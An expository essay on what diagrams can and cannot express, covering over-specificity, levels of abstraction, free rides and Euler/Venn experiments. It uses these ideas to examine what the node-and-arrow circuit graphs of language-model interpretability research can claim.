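# What diagrams cannot easily say: abstraction, alternatives, negation and uncertainty, with the case of neural circuit graphs

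## Diagrams, sentences and circuit graphs: the background

A diagram is a drawing in which marks and their arrangement represent things and the relations between them. Maps, family trees, wiring plans and Venn diagrams are examples. People have reasoned with diagrams for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001), the idea that reasoning consists only of a sequence of sentences dates from the twentieth century, and earlier logicians and mathematicians accepted diagrams as a means of inference. In recent decades, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have returned to the subject, asking what diagrams can and cannot convey and why some make a problem easy.

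Much of the difficulty comes from small words like "or", "not", "every", "only if" and "perhaps", which have no obvious counterpart in most drawings. Someone can write that the key is in the kitchen or the hall without choosing between them, but anyone marking the key on a floor plan has to put the cross somewhere or invent a new mark and explain it.

The same difficulty arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers who study the inner workings of language models often present their findings as circuit graphs. In these drawings, arrows connect the parts of a network that seem to produce some behaviour. How much a reader can conclude from such a graph depends on what arrows can convey.

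### Three representation systems

A representation system is a kind of drawing or language together with the rules for which marks it allows and what they mean. Logicians call the rules for allowed marks syntax and the rules for meaning semantics. Both notions come from the study of sentences, but they also apply to diagrams. In 1994 the logician Sun-Joo Shin gave a version of Venn diagrams a syntax and a semantics as exact as those of symbolic logic. English is an untidy representation system, and a much larger one than the three described below.

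Euler circles are named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, who used them in his *Letters to a German Princess* (1768) to illustrate arguments about classes of things. Each circle stands for a class. Drawing circle A wholly inside circle B means that all A are B, and drawing the two circles apart means that no A is B. Both rules follow from the convention that every object has a single place on the page, which is inside a circle exactly when the object belongs to that circle's class. The same convention covers a third circle without any added rules.

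Euler used partial overlap for "Some A is B", but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same figure could equally mean "Some A is not B" or "Some B is not A". It has no definite meaning without further conventions.

A feature table has a row for each thing and a column for each property. A circle in a cell means the thing has the property, and a blank means it doesn't.

| | speaks French | drives |
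| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | ○ | ○ |
| Ben | | ○ |

The circles in this table show that Ada speaks French and drives, and that Ben drives. The blank is as informative as the circles, because it shows that Ben does not speak French.

The last of the three is the node-and-arrow graph, which consists of labelled points, called nodes, with arrows between some of them. One circle inside another looks rather like one class inside another, but an arrow's appearance gives little indication of what it means. An arrow can mean "is a parent of" in a family tree and "must finish before" in a building schedule, so the reader needs a stated rule. In circuit graphs the rule is roughly that an arrow from X to Y means that X contributes directly to Y, and what the graph claims depends a good deal on how "contributes" is defined.

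### What a system can express, and how easily a reader gets it out

In a 1987 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as seminal, Herbert Simon and Jill Larkin distinguished whether a system can represent a given piece of information at all from how much work a reader must do to extract it. They called two representations informationally equivalent if they have the same content, and computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same inferences can be made easily and quickly from both. Using one problem from physics and one from geometry, they argued that a diagram and a list of sentences could have the same content and still differ greatly in how easy they are to use. The layout of a diagram shortens the search for the relevant facts, and readers can see some relations that they would have to work out from sentences.

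To draw the premises "All C are A" and "All A are B" with Euler circles, one puts C inside A and A inside B. This also puts C inside B, so the diagram shows that "All C are B" without anyone having to deduce it. Conclusions that appear in this way are called free rides.

The test for the first question is whether a system can express a statement p *alone*. Being able to draw p is not enough, because the drawing may also convey a good deal else. A system can express p alone if its rules allow at least one drawing from which a reader may read off p, and everything else the reader may read off that drawing follows from p. The nested circles pass because the other statement they convey, "All C are B", follows from what the maker wanted to convey.

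The feature table cannot express only that Ada or Ben speaks French. Any table that guarantees the truth of this statement has a circle in the French column for Ada, for Ben, or for both, and none of those facts follows from the statement. In *Inferential and Expressive Capacities of Graphical Representations*, Shimojima (2004) uses the term specificity for this inability to express a piece of information without choosing further information that does not follow from it. A more descriptive name is over-specificity. The problem depends on the system of representation, since English can express the same statement without adding anything, and a table with richer marks might too.

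All this concerns drawings on paper or on a screen, not pictures in the head. The literature sometimes makes the two hard to separate, because several of the writers whom Shimojima credits with the idea of specificity, including George Berkeley and Zenon Pylyshyn, were discussing ideas or mental images. Psychologists still dispute whether the mind contains picture-like images at all, but anyone can inspect the rules of a feature table without settling that dispute. A limit on what the table can express also need not limit what its reader can think.

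### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. The simple units inside an MLP are called neurons, and a neuron's activity on a given text is a number.

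Researchers look for features to describe the computation in human terms. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that they treat as representing one recognisable property, such as the presence of the word "digital". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor features, so researchers often train a second network to re-describe the activity using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

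A circuit graph is a node-and-arrow drawing of the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's whole computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons or features, and its weighted arrows represent causal influence. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. They allow both nodes and arrows to depend on the input, so the circuit may differ from one text to the next.

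Researchers usually check such a graph by interfering with the network. In ablation, also called noising, they remove or corrupt a component's activity during a normal run and see what changes. One form, zero ablation, sets the activity to zero, which is simple but may put the network into a state it never otherwise enters. Another, mean ablation, sets the activity to its average over a body of texts.

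Arora and colleagues used mean ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with sentence openings such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". They ablated everything outside a proposed circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Then they ablated the circuit itself, which should remove almost all of the preference if the circuit is good. Averaged over four such tasks, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both measures.

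Denoising goes in the opposite direction. The researcher starts from a corrupted run, restores one component's normal activity and checks what behavior returns. With the same pair of openings, one could run the model on "The parent", give a single neuron the activity it had on "The parents", and see whether the preference for "are" comes back.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a circuit graph for a single prompt. Its weighted arrows show how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the current form. In one example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation, and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph is meant to show how the model does this.

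The first step is to build a replacement model. The team trained a network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the original model's MLPs while keeping few features active. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When these features replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a varied set of prompts.

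A replacement model that matches the original model's output only half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but they note that this does not guarantee that the mechanisms match. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

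What the freezing buys is linearity. If a source feature s has activity a_s, and w_{s→t} is the weight with which it acts on a target feature t in the local model, then the arrow from s to t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

and the total input to t is the sum of the arrows that arrive there:

h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}.

Suppose a "Digital" feature has activity 2 and weight 0.5 into a target feature, and an "Analytics" feature has activity 3 and weight 0.4 into the same target. Each arrow's value is activity times weight, so the arrows have values of 1.0 and 1.2, and if nothing else feeds the target, its input is 2.2. A negative arrow would lower the sum. The target becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold, so the calculation is linear only up to that input. The weights also include routes through the attention patterns, which are frozen as they were for this prompt, so an arrow's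 value is partly specific to this prompt.

Besides active features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error. An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the features failed to reproduce. It has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it. Sometimes this hardly matters, but when the model refused a deliberately garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

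A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning deletes the nodes and arrows whose total influence on the output, direct and through chains of arrows, falls below a chosen threshold. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 236 nodes at a lenient threshold, 55 at their default and 27 at a stricter one. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph still accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58. The published figures are simpler still, because the researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes.

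In the finished "DAG" graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the right initials. The word "National" has hardly any influence there. The team guesses that it works mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

Since the arrows describe the replacement model, the team then tested them on the original. Reversing the sign of the "Digital" features' activity weakened a group of features that promotes "DA", and so did doing the same to the "Analytics" features. Across pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. This is good evidence that the arrows reflect real influences in the original model, though individual arrows may still be wrong.

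The method spread quickly. Within about two months, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several laboratories. By May 2026, Shen, Tan and colleagues had used attribution graphs, with the same formula for the arrows, as one part of a system that checks whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026).

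Current methods also automate much of what was done by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own neurons as nodes, without a transcoder. It keeps neurons whose attribution exceeds a cut-off, by default 0.5% of the summed scores of the five most likely outputs. An algorithm groups neurons that play similar roles, and language models write and score a description of each group. The labels take less work to produce and the grouping is more consistent, but the drawing is still made of nodes and weighted arrows. The paper lists questions that remain uninvestigated, including whether one circuit supports generalisations about other outputs.

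In a toy graph, features A and B each send an arrow to feature C, and C sends an arrow to the answer, much as "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed the features that promote "DA". Even in a graph this simple, a reader cannot tell whether C needs both A and B or only one of them, which prompts the arrows hold for, or how confident to be that the arrows exist.

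## Over-specificity: why a drawing says more than its maker means

The toy graph shows too little about how A and B combine. A drawing can also show too much. The feature table for Ada and Ben, for example, could not show that one of them speaks French without showing which one. Philosophers had encountered the same problem by the early eighteenth century, in a dispute about triangles.

John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, thought that people form general ideas only with effort, and gave the idea of a triangle as an example. It must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene (with three unequal sides), but "all and none of these at once". Locke called it something imperfect that cannot exist. Henry Lee attacked this account in 1702, and George Berkeley did so more famously in 1710. The article *Locke's Triangles* (1988) argues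 that commentators have widely misread the passage. Even if they have, Berkeley's objection is useful for what it implies about pictures.

Berkeley writes in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* that he can imagine a man with two heads, or a hand without its body, but that any hand he imagines has some particular shape and colour. He concludes that he cannot conceive of qualities separately if they could not exist separately, and he suspects that most people are like him. On this view, nobody can imagine a triangle that has no particular angles.

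### From imagined triangles to drawn ones

Berkeley was writing about ideas, but Stenning and Oberlander (1994) apply his point to pictures in *Spatial Inclusion and Analogy for Set Membership*. A picture of a triangle has definite angles and definite ratios between its sides, whereas the word "triangle" specifies neither.

1. Every drawn triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene.
2. A drawing represents its subject as having the shape that the drawing itself has.
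3. So a drawing of a triangle represents it as being of one of these kinds in particular.
4. The bare information that something is a triangle does not imply which kind it is.
5. So no drawing can express that information alone.

The first premise follows from simple geometry if the lines are straight. The second is much more doubtful, because a teacher who sketches a triangle on a blackboard rarely means that the triangle under discussion has exactly those angles. Proofs that use Euclid's figures depend on readers knowing which features of the drawing to ignore.

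In 1969, Daniel Dennett used something close to the second premise to argue that a mental image cannot be a picture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* sets out his argument. People who imagine a striped tiger usually cannot say how many stripes it has, but Dennett held that every picture of a tiger has a definite number. He also gave the example of a tall woman in a hat. If her wrists are in view, a picture must show her either with or without a watch, but someone imagining her may not have decided whether she is wearing one.

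Ned Block, Jerry Fodor and Michael Tye replied that Dennett was treating all pictures as if they were photographs. Someone who draws a stick figure of the woman may leave open what is on her wrists, and a sensible viewer will not conclude that she has no watch.

The reply works less well for the tiger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that omitting a detail differs from depicting it indeterminately, and even a crude sketch of a striped tiger has a definite number of stripes on it. Fink (2019), in *How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?*, uses a cartoon tiger to distinguish the number of stripes drawn on the paper from the number on the animal. The cartoon has exactly 13 drawn stripes, but it leaves open how many the animal has, because part of the body is out of sight and two of the visible stripes might be ends of the same one. Fodor went further and suggested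 that a blurred picture might not even have a definite number of marks.

The silent sketch therefore shows that the second premise is not true of all drawings. A mark's properties carry over to the subject only if the rules for reading the drawing give them that meaning. When the rules do, Berkeley's difficulty returns. In the British Army, a corporal wears two stripes on the sleeve and a sergeant wears three. An artist can leave the sleeve out of the picture, but then the picture conveys nothing about rank. An artist who wants to show only that the soldier is a corporal or a sergeant can't draw either two stripes or three, because each number specifies a single rank.

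### Shimojima's printer table

Shimojima (2002), in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, shows in detail how a system becomes over-specific, meaning that it cannot express a given statement without also expressing something else. A system can be over-specific about some statements but not others.

His example is a feature table for ink-jet printers, with a row for each of six models and a column for each of six functions, F1 to F6. Circles and blanks mean the same as in the table for Ada and Ben. The rules require every row and column to be present.

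Suppose someone wants to record only that exactly two printer models have function F1. The table needs two circles in the F1 column, and each must go in a particular row, so the table also shows which two models have the function. The other five columns contain 30 more cells, and each will hold either a circle or a blank, both of which are claims about a particular model. A reader can still get the original fact by counting the circles under F1, but the table also states 36 separate facts, one for each cell.

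With 36 cells and two options for each, there are 2^36 possible tables, or about 69 billion. The statement about F1 is true in 15 × 2^30 of them, about 16 billion, because there are 15 ways to choose two models out of six and the other 30 cells can be filled in any way. (The paper has 5 where it should have 15.) Anyone who draws a table to express the statement adds unwanted information by selecting one of those 16 billion possibilities, although the statement allows them all.

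Shimojima explains this by an exact match between tables and situations. Every table has exactly one complete pattern of circles and blanks, and each pattern corresponds to exactly one complete description of the printers. Any two of these descriptions conflict somewhere. If a statement leaves several of them open, a table that expresses it can show only one, so it includes at least one fact that is false in another and therefore doesn't follow from the statement. The only information such a table can express without adding anything is a complete description of all the printers. Even "None of models A, B and C has F2" leaves 2^33 tables to choose from.

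The match also lets a reader see at a glance that a column is empty or that one row has more circles than another. Shimojima traces free rides to this match too. He argues that a match of this kind is present wherever a graphical system combines easy inference and rich content with inflexibility. He doesn't claim that these must go together, and he notes that Venn diagrams provide many free rides without being severely over-specific.

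A maker can remove some of the excess by leaving things out. If the rules allowed tables with missing columns, someone could draw only the F1 column, which would remove 30 of the 36 facts. They would still have to put the two circles in particular rows, and so pick one of the 15 pairs. Omission helps a maker who wants to leave out a subject entirely, but not one who wants to make a weak claim about it, such as how many models have a function without specifying which.

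Over-specificity is distinct from vagueness. "Exactly two models have F1" is precise, with no borderline cases, unlike "Some of these printers are fast", but the table still has to show which two. Drawing vaguely would not solve the problem. A smudged circle across the line between two rows makes it unclear which cell is marked, but the table has no rule that makes the smudge mean "one of these two models".

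### Minimal, limited and unlimited abstraction

In *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander of the University of Edinburgh proposed that graphical representations limit abstraction and thereby make information easier to process. Abstraction here means leaving open which of several definite cases holds.

One way to measure a drawing's specificity is to count its models. In logic, a model of a representation is a complete situation in which the representation is true. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, call a system primitively specific if each of its diagrams has exactly one model. In later work they use the term minimal abstraction. *Abstraction, Visualisation and Graphical Proof*, by Pineda, Lee and Garza, describes the complete scheme, which also includes systems of limited and unlimited abstraction.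 These two differ in the kind of key they allow, where a key is whatever a reader has to be told to interpret the drawing.

The French column of the table for Ada and Ben is small enough to show all three classes.

| Abstraction | What the key allows | Example | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | a circle for yes, a blank for no | Ada ○, Ben blank | 1 |
| Limited | also a dash for "yes or no" | Ada –, Ben – | 4 |
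| Unlimited | also notes that relate one cell to another | Ada –, Ben –, and the note "at least one of them speaks French" | 3 |

The rule for the dash lets it stand for a range of values, whatever the other cells contain. Pineda and colleagues report that Stenning and Oberlander call this kind of rule a terminological key and allow no other kind of key in limited systems. The note in the last row is an assertional key, because it makes what one cell may contain depend on what another cell contains.

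Diagrams with limited abstraction still cannot express some statements. With dashes, the French column can have one, two or four models, but not the three that "Ada or Ben speaks French" requires. Stenning and Oberlander call the abstraction limited because a system may have no single diagram for a given set of models. They think almost all diagrams in actual use are of this intermediate kind. Hyperproof, a program for teaching logic, is one example.

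The classification also covers written notation. Pineda and colleagues give the tally sum "111 + 11 = 11111" as an example of minimal abstraction, since a reader who knows the notation can interpret it in only one way. If a key states that X and Y each stand for one or two, then "X + 1 = Y + 1" has two models, since X and Y can both be one or both be two. A rule that makes the value of X depend on whether Y and Z are equal puts a notation in the unlimited class, which also includes English.

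### What keys can and cannot restore

Stenning and Oberlander address the question of why drawings should be limited at all if a key can always leave open what the drawing does not. They agree that keys work well for single symbols. A mapmaker can let squares stand for zebras, and a triangular icon can stand for triangles in general, much as the word does, provided no rule gives a meaning to the icon's angles. A designer can also let a cylinder stand for an object of unknown shape.

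Relations between symbols are much harder to leave open, as their chessboard example shows. Suppose someone wants to record only which half of the board a pawn is on. This takes one convention, which tells readers to treat the pawn's position as accurate only to the nearest half. Adding a second piece creates many spatial relations on the page, and readers need to know which ones count. They are meant to read off that both pieces are in the same half, but not that one is nearer the edge. More pieces, some with exactly known positions and others without, need more conventions. Eventually the list of conventions looks much like a list of the known facts about the pieces, and the drawing adds little to it.

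This argument seems right about relations, although it doesn't establish a sharp boundary. Stenning and Oberlander say they have no full account of which abstractions a convention can easily supply. At the time, they only expected experiments to confirm that pictures with such elaborate keys are not worth the trouble.

### Why fewer models should make inference easier

A conclusion follows from a representation if it is true in every model of that representation. When there is only one model, the reader can check the conclusion by looking. A table with ten dashes has 2^10 = 1,024 models, and a question that involves many of the dashes at once, such as whether more people speak French than drive, may require the reader to consider combinations of them. Many questions are easier because the answer is in one filled cell. But if a table can carry arbitrary notes, working out what follows can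 be as hard as reasoning in propositional logic, for which no known method is fast in every case.

The most specific system is not always the best, as Stenning and Oberlander show with Euler circles. Psychologists had usually assumed that each diagram had a single model, with something in every region. On that reading, a circle A inside a larger circle B means that all A are B and some B are not A. Someone given only "All A are B" then needs a second drawing, with the circles coinciding, for the case in which the two classes are the same. An argument with two premises may require every combination of such drawings, which is too many even though each one is easy to read.

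They solve this by adding a little abstraction. Shading marks the regions that must have members, and an unshaded region may or may not be empty. The premise "All A are B" now needs only one drawing, with A shaded inside B and the rest of B unshaded. For "Some C are not B", the part of C outside B is shaded. To combine the two premises, the reader makes the B circles coincide and arranges A and C to show as many kinds of individual as the premises permit. Since A lies inside B, it cannot overlap the shaded part of C. That part must have members, so the valid conclusion is "Some C are not A".

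So the theory predicts an advantage for systems that can leave open what the task needs left open, and little else. Stenning and Oberlander say that graphics may substantially hinder the reader if a task needs abstractions that the graphical system lacks. This condition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because one has to decide what a task requires before making a prediction.

Their evidence was fairly indirect. In 1994 they cited the long survival of Euler and Venn diagrams in logic teaching, which they called strong anecdotal evidence. The 1995 paper draws on text comprehension and on how people solve syllogisms in their heads, and it explains existing results by assuming an internal representation as specific as Euler's circles. That assumption may be right, but this evidence is about mental representation, and the advantage of a drawing on paper needs to be tested separately.

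### A test in teaching

Dobson (1999), in *Information enforcement and learning with interactive graphical systems*, reports two studies of whether specificity is a good criterion for choosing graphics to teach with. Dobson turned the principle into a number, the information enforcement metric, which is the ratio

(states that the representation system can support) / (states in the material being taught).

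If a lesson covers the four ways in which Ada and Ben may or may not speak French, circles and blanks give four possible columns and a ratio of 4/4, or 1. Allowing dashes as well gives nine possible columns and a ratio of 9/4. The higher the ratio, the more the system can express beyond what the lesson needs.

Dobson calculated ratios for several teaching systems and compared them with how much people learned from interactive software based on each. The article's keywords include Venn, Euler and Carroll, the last presumably for the square diagrams Lewis Carroll devised to teach logic. The principle predicted learning outcomes when highly expressive systems were compared with much more specific ones, but not when the systems were similarly specific. In the second study, students had more trouble with lexical conventions, the rules for what individual symbols mean, in the least specific system.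 Dobson took this as further reason to doubt that specificity is a good guide to design.

These results count more against the metric than against the theory behind it. The ratio depends on how many states a whole system can support, while Stenning and Oberlander's explanation depends on how many situations a single drawing leaves open, and one can change without the other. If the printer table gained a seventh function that the lesson never mentions, the number of possible tables would be multiplied by 64, but each table would still have exactly one model. Learning from software also differs from drawing a conclusion quickly once one knows the system. The trouble with conventions even fits Stenning and Oberlander's argument about the chessboard, where leaving more open meant giving readers more rules to remember.

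The theory explains why some drawings are easier to use than others, but here it helped in choosing between them only when the differences were large. It still explains well why a completed table is easier to use than a page of conditional statements. For two diagram systems of similar specificity, a teacher would probably learn more by checking which conventions students find easier to master.

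## Free rides: conclusions that a drawing gives without deduction

A completed table is easy to use partly because filling it in also puts conclusions on the page that a reader of sentences would have to work out. Such a conclusion is called a "free ride", a name the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1995 paper by Jon Barwise and Atsushi Shimojima. Shimojima developed the idea in a 1996 doctoral thesis and a 2015 book. The reader still has to notice a free ride and know how to interpret it, but doesn't have to deduce it.

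### Why nested circles give a valid conclusion

In the Euler circles for "All C are A" and "All A are B", the free ride was "All C are B". If circle C is inside circle A, and A is inside circle B, then C is inside B, whatever the circles represent. The conclusion is valid because classes follow a parallel rule: if all C are A and all A are B, then all C are B. As long as "inside" means "all", any containment that the geometry adds to the page is also true of the classes. Shimojima, in *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials* (2015), calls this kind of match consequence tracking.

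The match can disappear if the circles follow a different rule. Suppose each circle stands for a person, and putting Ada's circle inside Ben's means that Ada admires Ben. If Ben admires Cleo, his circle goes inside Cleo's, which puts Ada's circle inside Cleo's too. By the rule, this means that Ada admires Cleo, but Ada may never have heard of Cleo.

### Observational advantages

Free rides are defined by comparing a diagram with the sentences that someone translated into it. But people often have to choose between two representations when neither is a translation of the other. *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information* (Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima, 2017) extends the idea to cover this case.

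Some arrangements of marks express a claim that can be true or false, such as the line on a metro map that joins Piccadilly Circus to Green Park. The name printed beside a station expresses no claim and only identifies the station. A reader observes a statement by restating one or more of the claims in the drawing, without adding anything stronger. Anything else that follows from those claims has to be inferred.

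Suppose two representations, R and S, are true in exactly the same situations. A statement is an observational advantage of S over R if a reader can observe it from S but not from R. It is also a free ride if everything in R can be observed from S, as it could be if S were a translation of R. Stapleton and colleagues do not require this of observational advantages, so free rides are one kind of observational advantage.

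Under the broader definition, sentences can have an advantage over diagrams. For example, the sentences "P and Q are the same class" and "P and R have no members in common" have the same content as two separate Euler diagrams, one with P and Q coinciding and the other with Q and R apart. A reader can see from the second sentence that P and R share no members, but has to combine the two diagrams to infer it.

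Stapleton and colleagues prove that any finite list of statements that one class is part of another, or identical to it, can be turned into a single Euler diagram with the same content. The classes may be compound, such as "everything in P or Q". A reader can observe in the diagram every statement of this kind that follows from the list and uses only its labels, but can observe in the list only the statements written there.

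The proof uses zones, which are regions inside some of the circles and outside all the others. Three circles allow eight zones, counting the one outside them all. Leaving a zone out of a diagram means that nothing belongs in it. "All C are A" removes the zone inside C alone and the zone inside B and C only. "All A are B" removes the zone inside A alone and the zone inside A and C only. "All C are B" is true if nothing is in C without being in B, which requires two zones to be missing. The first premise removes one of them, C alone, and the second removes the other, A and C only, so a drawing that combines the premises already shows the conclusion.

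The part of the result about sentences is less impressive because it is true almost by definition. Under the paper's rules, the only sentence a reader can observe from a sentence is itself. Even "Q and P have no members in common" doesn't count as observable from "P and Q have no members in common". Stapleton and colleagues conclude that a diagram is sometimes worth infinitely many sentences, but many of those are rewordings that any reader would accept immediately.

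They also accept that observing has a cost. In one of their examples, a reader would have to find two awkwardly shaped regions in a five-circle diagram to see that they don't overlap, although the same fact takes only a few short steps to infer from the sentences. Making the diagram can be hard work too. They mention the premises "everything in P or Q is in R" and "everything in R is in P", which take some thought to draw. The finished diagram shows at once that P and R coincide. (The paper adds that P and Q coincide, which doesn't follow, since Q may be smaller.)

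The theorem also depends on allowing empty regions. If every region on the page had to have members, a circle A inside a larger circle B would no longer have the same content as the sentence "All A are B".

### Why free rides and over-specificity occur together

Shimojima's table of six printer models and six functions shows how the exact match between complete tables and complete states of the world produces both effects. Suppose the premises are these:

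- Model A has functions F1 and F3 and no others.
- Model B has F3 and F4 and no others.
- Model C has F1, F3 and F6 and no others.

Entering these facts leaves the F2 column blank in all three rows, so a reader can see that none of the three models has F2.

Together the premises fix 18 cells and leave 18 open, so they are true in 2^18, or 262,144, tables. The conclusion fixes only three cells, so it is true in 2^33 tables. These include all 262,144 tables in which the premises are true, because each of those has a blank in the three relevant cells. The maker therefore cannot draw the premises without also drawing the conclusion. Each table corresponds to exactly one complete state of the printers, so the conclusion is true in every state in which the premises are true, and is therefore valid.

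But the maker has to draw one particular table out of the 262,144. They must choose a circle or a blank for each of the 18 cells for the other three models, even though the premises give no information about those models. So the same drawing contains a valid conclusion and 18 unsupported claims, and a reader who didn't know the premises could not tell them apart.

Venn diagrams largely escape this trade-off, and Shimojima left the reason for further work. One possible reason is that a Venn diagram keeps all the zones on the page and uses shading to show which are empty. An unshaded zone may or may not have members, so the maker can leave a question open by not shading. Drawing "All C are A" still shades two zones, and drawing "All A are B" shades two more. Those four include both zones that "All C are B" needs to exclude. The free ride requires only that exclusions accumulate on the page,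 so the drawing doesn't have to describe a complete state.

On this analysis Venn diagrams offer most of the benefit without the main cost, and one would expect readers to do well with them.

### Tests with readers

In *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations* (2021), Blake and colleagues tested this expectation in two online experiments. Each question gave five facts about people who had visited various countries, in sentences like "Everyone who visited Croatia visited Denmark" and "No one visited both Albania and Oman". Participants then chose, from five options, the one statement that had to be true. The right answer began with "Everyone" in half of the 20 questions and with "No one" in the other half. A reader could always observe the right answer in the diagram but had to infer it from the text.

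The first experiment, with 404 participants, compared text alone with text plus a diagram. The second, with 417, showed the diagrams without text. The experiments used Euler diagrams, Venn diagrams and linear diagrams, in which each class is a horizontal line and shared members appear as overlaps between lines. Each participant saw only one format.

| Format | Accuracy, diagram shown with text | Accuracy, diagram shown alone |
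| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only (comparison group) | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Linear diagram | 87.6% | 89.5% |
| Venn diagram | 51.1% | 60.0% |
| Euler diagram | 91.0% | 90.7% |

Euler and linear diagrams greatly improved accuracy. The odds of a correct answer were 6.7 times as high with a linear diagram and text as with text alone (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 10.0). In the first experiment, the diagrams also cut the average time per question from about 48 seconds to 30.

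Adding a Venn diagram to the text made no difference to accuracy overall. It raised accuracy on "No one" questions from 41.8% to 51.8%, but lowered it on "Everyone" questions from 60.4% to 50.3%. Accuracy was higher with Venn diagrams alone. Even then, the gain reported in the paper's results section is clear only for "No one" questions, although the later discussion describes a gain on both kinds.

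These figures may make Venn diagrams look better than they are. Of the 125 people who dropped out of the first experiment, 54 were in the Venn group, and those who stayed were perhaps more able or more patient. In the second experiment, most of the dropouts were in the text group, with the Venn group next, so text may also look better than it is.

All three kinds of diagram offered the same free rides, so free rides alone cannot explain why accuracy was 91% with one and 51% with another. Blake and colleagues suggest that people easily pick out a whole circle or line, whereas a Venn reader has to assemble the relevant region from pieces. In a Venn diagram of five overlapping ellipses, each ellipse is cut into 16 parts by the others. Stenning and Lemon (1999), in *Aligning logical and psychological perspectives*, had already argued that any account of how well diagrams work must consider how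 available their constraints are to the user. The Venn results support that view, since they suggest that a conclusion can be present in a diagram in the logician's sense and still be hard to find.

People in the experiments received finished diagrams, so the results don't account for the effort of drawing them. The results are good evidence that a well-chosen diagram helps someone who receives it, but the benefit might be much smaller for someone who has to draw it from the sentences.

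### False free rides

The geometry put Ada's circle inside Cleo's, but the result was not true of the people. This is a false free ride, a conclusion that comes from the drawing's geometry or conventions and does not follow from what was drawn. The table of contents of Shimojima's 2015 book lists a similar possibility as "invalid rides". The admiration example is easy to reject, since nobody would choose that rule, but false free rides also arise in ordinary Euler circles.

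The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Lemon and Pratt with a case in which overlapping circles represent classes with members in common. Circles are convex, meaning that they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The case relies on Helly's theorem, which states that if every three of four convex regions in the plane share a point, then all four share a point.

Now take four premises about the speakers of Arabic (A), Bengali (B), Cantonese (C) and Dutch (D):

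- Someone speaks A, B and C.
- Someone speaks A, B and D.
- Someone speaks A, C and D.
- Someone speaks B, C and D.

It doesn't follow that anyone speaks all four. Four people are enough to show this.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | ○ | ○ | ○ | |
| Person 2 | ○ | ○ | | ○ |
| Person 3 | ○ | | ○ | ○ |
| Person 4 | | ○ | ○ | ○ |

In set notation, A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {1, 2, 4}, C = {1, 3, 4} and D = {2, 3, 4}. Any three of these sets share exactly one member, and no number is in all four.

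With circles, however, drawing the four premises always produces a region inside all four circles. To see why, suppose we mark a point in each triple overlap and name it after the circle left out, so that point a is inside B, C and D, point b is inside A, C and D, and so on. Either one point lies within the triangle formed by the other three, or the four points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross.

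Suppose a lies within the triangle formed by b, c and d. All three corners are inside circle A, so the whole triangle is too, including a. Since a is also inside B, C and D, it lies in all four circles.

Suppose instead that the line from a to b crosses the line from c to d. Points a and b are both inside C and D, so the line between them is too. Points c and d are both inside A and B, and so is the line between them. The crossing point is on both lines, so it is inside all four circles. The same argument works whichever way the points are paired, and also covers the limiting cases where some of them line up or coincide.

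The encyclopedia entry lists only three of the four premises, omitting the one about A, B and D, and those three are not enough to guarantee that all four sets overlap. One can draw A, B and D as circles that overlap in pairs around a small gap, and C as a large circle around them all. This drawing satisfies the three listed premises, but no point is inside all four circles. The omitted premise rules it out by requiring A, B and D to share a point.

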